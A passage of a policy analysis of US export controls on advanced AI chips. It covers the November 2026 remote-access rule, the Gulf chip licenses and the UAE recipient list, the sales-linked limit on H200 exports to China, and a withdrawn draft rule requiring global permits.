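A supplier that sent the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would be in a much weaker position, because BIS maintains that the license requirement for such shipments never lapsed. The supplier would have to argue that the May 2025 announcement appeared to suspend the requirement, since the paragraph containing it by then came from the Diffusion Rule.

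Exporters were also unsure about the permissions in the rule. A company shipping chips to a server factory, for example, might not have known whether it could rely on the manufacturing exception while BIS was treating the rule as defunct. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described a lack of clarity until November 2026 about parts of the rule that had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance.

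### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in a new interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. Following an executive order, BIS now uses the term "super intelligence," or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence," but the controls cover the same classes of chips and computers as before.

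The main new control is on data centers that serve customers from tier three. Chinese companies needed a license to import advanced chips, but they could rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

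Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered in tier three or whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The section does not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export. If a data center starts serving such a customer after it has received the chips, its owner or operator may need the license instead, because export law can treat a change in how a chip is used as a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack.

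"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each, or 760 chips, would just exceed that threshold. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import each year as a small order, and about 1.5 percent of one country's allocation.

BIS applies the threshold to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work as a unit. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 12.64 million TPP, and the control applies. If it rents 700 at each of ten unconnected sites run by different companies, every site is below the threshold, although the customer has 7,000 H100s altogether. Chips scattered like that would be poorly suited to training one large model but could still run a model that answers many users' questions.

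The new control covers training and running AI models, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. A Malaysian data center could apparently rent 5,000 H100s to ByteDance to recommend TikTok videos without triggering the control, but the control would apply if ByteDance used the same chips to train a chatbot. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, but an operator would also have to know what the customer was doing with the chips.

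### Licenses by country

The new rule also restores the older license requirements based on destination. These cover three groups of countries of concern in the export regulations, D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). The groups include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it judged the risk of diversion to be higher than normal. All five were in tier two. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

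Buyers in the five countries do not need this license if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files reports. The reports are monthly and the first cycle began on December 1, 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the 7 percent limit it would have faced as a universal VEU, while a Malaysian competitor needs a license for its chips. Buyers in India, Poland and Switzerland have neither an allocation nor a general license requirement.

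The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously offered governments larger allocations in return for assurances. In the new rule, it instead warned that a country that tolerated evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

The rule took effect when BIS published it on November 19, 2026, with up to 30 days' grace for certain shipments already on their way. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to tier-three companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions." BIS may have chosen this threat because an operator that keeps serving an existing customer has not obviously exported or transferred anything, but it may still need more chips, which BIS can refuse.

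BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier data-center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster called these claims contestable and suggested that companies consider raising concerns in their comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the change as rescinding the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" that the Diffusion Rule had made, but it kept two of those other changes.

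| Diffusion Rule provision | Status since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | Replaced by requirements for the older country groups, the five added countries and data centers serving tier three |
| Country allocation of 790 million TPP | Removed |
| Percentage limits for universal VEUs and quarterly limits for national VEUs | Removed |
| Exceptions for small orders and for buyers from tier one | Removed |
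| Control on model weights, and the related warning to cloud providers | Removed |
| Exception for chips in factories and warehouses | Still in force |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Still in force |

The separate license requirement for companies with headquarters in tier three also remains.

The limits are gone, but it is less clear what happened to the rest of the data-center VEU program, which is older than the limits. Gayed lists the whole data-center framework in section 748.15 among the deletions. If that is correct, BIS ended the earlier program as well as undoing the Diffusion Rule.

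The two surviving provisions are useful without quotas. Factories in countries where exports require a license can still use the manufacturing exception, and the new data center control depends on the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

### How durable the allocations were

Commerce abandoned the three-year limits 118 days after publishing them, without first amending a word of the regulations.

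The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS works, exempts its rules from most court review and from the usual requirement to propose a regulation and take comments before adopting it. These exemptions let the Biden administration put a worldwide licensing system into law a week before leaving office, and made it easier for the next administration to drop it. A company that wanted the allocations to continue had little chance of getting a court to order BIS to enforce them.

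The allocations stayed in the codified text until November 2026, so a new administration, or Commerce if it changed its mind, could have revived them by withdrawing the non-enforcement policy. BIS would now have to issue a new rule, though it could again do so without proposing it first.

Even a generous allocation was a poor basis for a data-center operator's long-term plans. The operator might spend years finding land, power and financing for a site, while officials could quickly reverse the policy that allowed it to fill the site with chips. Congress could have made the allocations harder to repeal by putting them in a statute, but BIS might still not have enforced them, and fixed numbers in a statute would have been harder to raise as chips improved.

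## How the United States set chip quantities afterwards

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the US government still had to decide how many advanced chips certain foreign buyers could have. It negotiated amounts with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and it tied sales to China to domestic sales. It also drafted a new worldwide licensing system, then withdrew it before publication.

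### Negotiated amounts for the Gulf

In 2025 the United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). During President Trump's visit that May, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners.

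Licenses for Gulf companies took another six months. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, as Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, so its license covered less than 6 percent of the planned purchase.

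Commerce stated the amount as a number of chips of a particular model rather than in TPP. The next table uses about 60,000 TPP for a GB300, a figure implied by the CSIS chart that converted the country allocation into newer chips. Humain did not specify the models in its plans, so the last two rows assume GB300s.

| Amount | Chips | Billion TPP | Multiple of the country allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
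| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 50,000 H100s | 0.79 | 1 |
| National VEU limit, late 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| License for G42 or Humain, each | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| National VEU limit, 2027 | 320,000 H100s | 5.06 | 6.4 |
| Humain's deployment plan of October 2026 | 27,000 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Humain's purchase plan of November 2025 | 600,000 | 36 | 46 |

The licensed amounts were close to the abandoned rule's limit for a national VEU, and that limit would have risen above them in April 2026. The promised amounts were far larger. Even 200,000 H100s would total 3.16 billion TPP, four times the UAE's allocation, and 200,000 GB300s would total 12 billion.

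The United States allowed G42 and Humain 35,000 chips each, even though negotiation, unlike a uniform cap, should have let it fit the amount to each buyer. The Commerce Department did not explain how it arrived at that number.

### The conditions

Commerce said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them, but it did not publish the requirements. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the wider agreements told Bloomberg the agreements included terms against diverting technology to hostile countries, but would not describe the conditions on the two licenses. G42 had already promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had promised not to buy Huawei's equipment.

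The role of investment is less clear. The UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. Its ambassador's statement welcoming the approval also described Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chip manufacturing (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Commerce's own statement mentions no investment condition, so an outsider cannot tell whether Commerce would have approved more chips in return for a larger pledge.

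The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the approvals as a regulatory precedent, but another government would have trouble following that precedent without knowing what G42 and Humain had agreed to do.

### What the Gulf has received

By the end of August 2026, Humain was serving customers in Saudi Arabia with systems built on AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Fifty of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

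G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate in the UAE to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). None of these announcements includes the number of chips delivered under the November 2025 licenses.

### From a quantity to a list of names

In July 2026, BIS largely replaced licensing with a list of approved recipients in the UAE. As it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients can receive advanced chips without a license. The list covers three groups:

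- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS gave no quantity limit when it explained the change. It called the access consistent with the May 2025 agreement but did not say whether that agreement still caps the UAE's total or, if it does, who would track it. Other companies can ask to join the list through an advisory opinion, which BIS decides case by case.

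The main condition on G42 and Core42 is that they must become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. BIS did not define the term in its explanation. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 would still have faced limits if it had moved its headquarters to the United States, but they would have been different ones.

A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement left no room for debate within the administration over companies like G42, whose earlier licenses had been contentious partly because they might serve Chinese customers. Each license application had given other departments a chance to object. Senator Warren also criticized the change, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A published formula would have given critics a standard for judging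 the number of chips, though it would not have ruled out favoritism.

The Emirati list serves much the same purpose as the data-center VEU program that BIS opened in October 2024, but BIS does not appear to have approved any operator under that program. Microsoft, Oracle and G42 obtained licenses for their projects in the UAE, and BIS then created the Emirati list for all three. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) states that suppliers must check that the recipient and every end user are on the list. Neither that summary nor BIS's explanation mentions accounting for chips twice a year.

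### Half of what American customers receive

The United States had reviewed license applications for China under a presumption of denial rather than a quota. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. BIS carried this out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

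The policy includes a volume limit. For the chip in the application,

**TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States**

The American total counts shipments from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers by that date, the limit would be half that, or 500,000 chips, which is about 7.9 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a tier-two country a tenth of that amount over three years.

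Because BIS compares quantities of the same chip, TPP cancels out, and an exporter could do the calculation by counting chips. The comparison also discourages companies from making a chip only for China, since a chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero.

Exporters still need a license. Staying below the limit is a condition for favorable review but does not guarantee approval. An exporter that exceeds the limit can still apply but faces the presumption of denial.

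### Who certifies the figure

The license applicant must tell BIS how many units have gone to American customers and show that exports to China will stay within the 50 percent limit. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the applicant's certification by any method it considered appropriate. Nvidia would have the sales records, but a server maker applying for its own license would need Nvidia's totals and the amounts other exporters had sent to China.

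Several exporters could also count on the same remaining allowance. Suppose the limit is 500,000, exports stand at 450,000, and two companies each apply to ship 50,000. Each could truthfully certify that its own order fits, although the two together would exceed the limit. To prevent this, BIS would have to subtract approved but unshipped orders from the remaining allowance.

The limit can rise but not fall, because it depends on cumulative sales. If American customers scrapped half of their H200s, the limit would stay the same. If they stopped buying H200s and moved to newer chips, it would stop growing, even if American computing power grew faster.

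The applicant also promises that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them, and that the Chinese buyer will screen remote users. The applicant must list the remote users it expects from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

### The laboratory and the tariff

An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chips' TPP, memory and connection speed, usually by testing a sample it picks from the batch. It does not confirm the number of chips or the American sales total, so the test cannot show whether an exporter has respected the 50 percent limit.

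The testing requirement helps the government collect money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China directly from abroad. To qualify for the new policy, an exporter therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first. On January 14, President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of such chips, with exceptions for those that support the domestic technology supply chain. Baker McKenzie concluded that the two measures together carried out his plan for a share of the revenue. The Covington alert *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) noted that the duty and the licensing policy use similar but not identical technical limits, so an exporter has to check a chip against both.

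Routing the chips through the United States also creates one customs record when they enter the country and another when they leave. BIS could compare both records with the exporter's figure for sales to China. It would still depend on the chipmaker's records for the US sales in the ratio, because domestic sales need no license.

### What reached China

Deliveries lagged far behind US approvals. The number of licensed buyers was growing in July 2026, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described shipments as negligible. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

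By then China was also issuing import licenses. The US licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required companies to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The reported limit for one Chinese company was 1.58 billion TPP, equal to a tier-two country's doubled allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

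In November, a House committee said that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China in six months. Some were for companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have totaled about 14 billion TPP, or 18 country allocations. Exports of that size would have fit within the limit only if American customers had received at least 1.8 million H200s. There is no public count of those American shipments.

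Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. It then stopped shipping them and announced no plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, but Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

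These figures are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's estimate of $40 million for 1,700 H100s is about $23,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost about $14 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sales, or the reported number may be too high.

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored in Hong Kong would count toward the 50 percent limit even though no mainland company could use them. Whatever the exact count, the immediate constraint on shipments in 2026 was Beijing's import policy, so that year's events are weak evidence of how well the US limit works.

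### The draft that Commerce withdrew

Commerce also tried to replace the worldwide system. In February 2026, it sent the White House budget office a draft that would have required American approval for AI chips going to any country. The draft reportedly set stricter terms for large orders than for small ones. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) said the draft would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers, and on what conditions.

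A White House official objected that the draft did not reflect the president's position on export controls or his policy of encouraging exports, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. Someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0." Another official played it down as a "very, very early set of ideas," although it was the sixth version, ran to 129 pages, and could not have left the Commerce Department without Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature.

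Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. The budget office posted a notice without giving a reason, and an administration official said only that the discussions had been preliminary (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). The White House objection is the most likely explanation, though the administration did not publicly confirm it.

Axios suggested a deeper conflict between a published schedule and President Trump's view of chip exports as leverage in talks with individual countries. Trump probably wanted a say in how many chips each country received. A schedule would have weakened his leverage, because a buyer that knows it qualifies for 1,000 chips has no need to offer anything for them. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach it had used in the Middle East.

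Like the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, reviewing orders by size doesn't limit the total number of chips a country can receive. BIS could have refused further orders once a country had received too many chips, but that would have amounted to an unpublished country cap.

### Who knows the limit and who keeps the count

The table compares the three methods with the Diffusion Rule's country allocation. The last row describes size-based review in general, because Commerce never published its draft.

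| Method | Who knows the limit in advance | Who keeps the count | Can outsiders check it? | How the limit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | Everyone | BIS, from licenses | Partly, from the public dashboard | Fixed through 2027, unless BIS raises it |
| Gulf licenses | The negotiators, until Commerce announces it | The companies and BIS, on undisclosed terms | No | By a new decision or agreement |
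| Sales-linked limit for China | Everyone knows the formula, but only the chipmaker has the sales data | The applicant, with checks by BIS | No | Rises with American sales of the same chip |
| Review by size of order | Everyone, if BIS publishes the thresholds, but nobody knows the total | BIS, order by order | Only if BIS publishes the licenses | When BIS changes the thresholds |

For a company planning a data center, the country allocation was, on paper, the easiest limit to use. A Brazilian operator could have looked up how much of its country's cap remained, but not how much its competitors would claim next. Other Saudi operators could learn almost nothing about their own chances from Humain's license. A Chinese buyer who knew the 50 percent formula still could not tell whether any room remained under it, because Nvidia does not publish its American sales by model.

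Public oversight also weakened. For China, the closest equivalent to the country dashboard was the House committee's release, which came out only after the government had approved the sales. BIS could have published totals without naming buyers.

The newer methods had some advantages. The sales-linked limit needed no forecast of the frontier, and it protected American buyers directly, which the country allocations did only by accident. The Gulf agreements let Washington ask for commitments tailored to a particular company, such as G42's break with Huawei. A negotiated amount could also change faster than a regulation. The UAE went from a licensed quantity to a list with no stated quantity in less than eight months.

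After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Gulf governments worried that the upheaval would slow Washington's approval of more chips, Hancock reported. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the existing deals were based on agreements between governments and would survive Huang's departure. Those agreements may protect the chips already licensed, but Humain still needs approval for most of the 600,000 chips it said it would buy.
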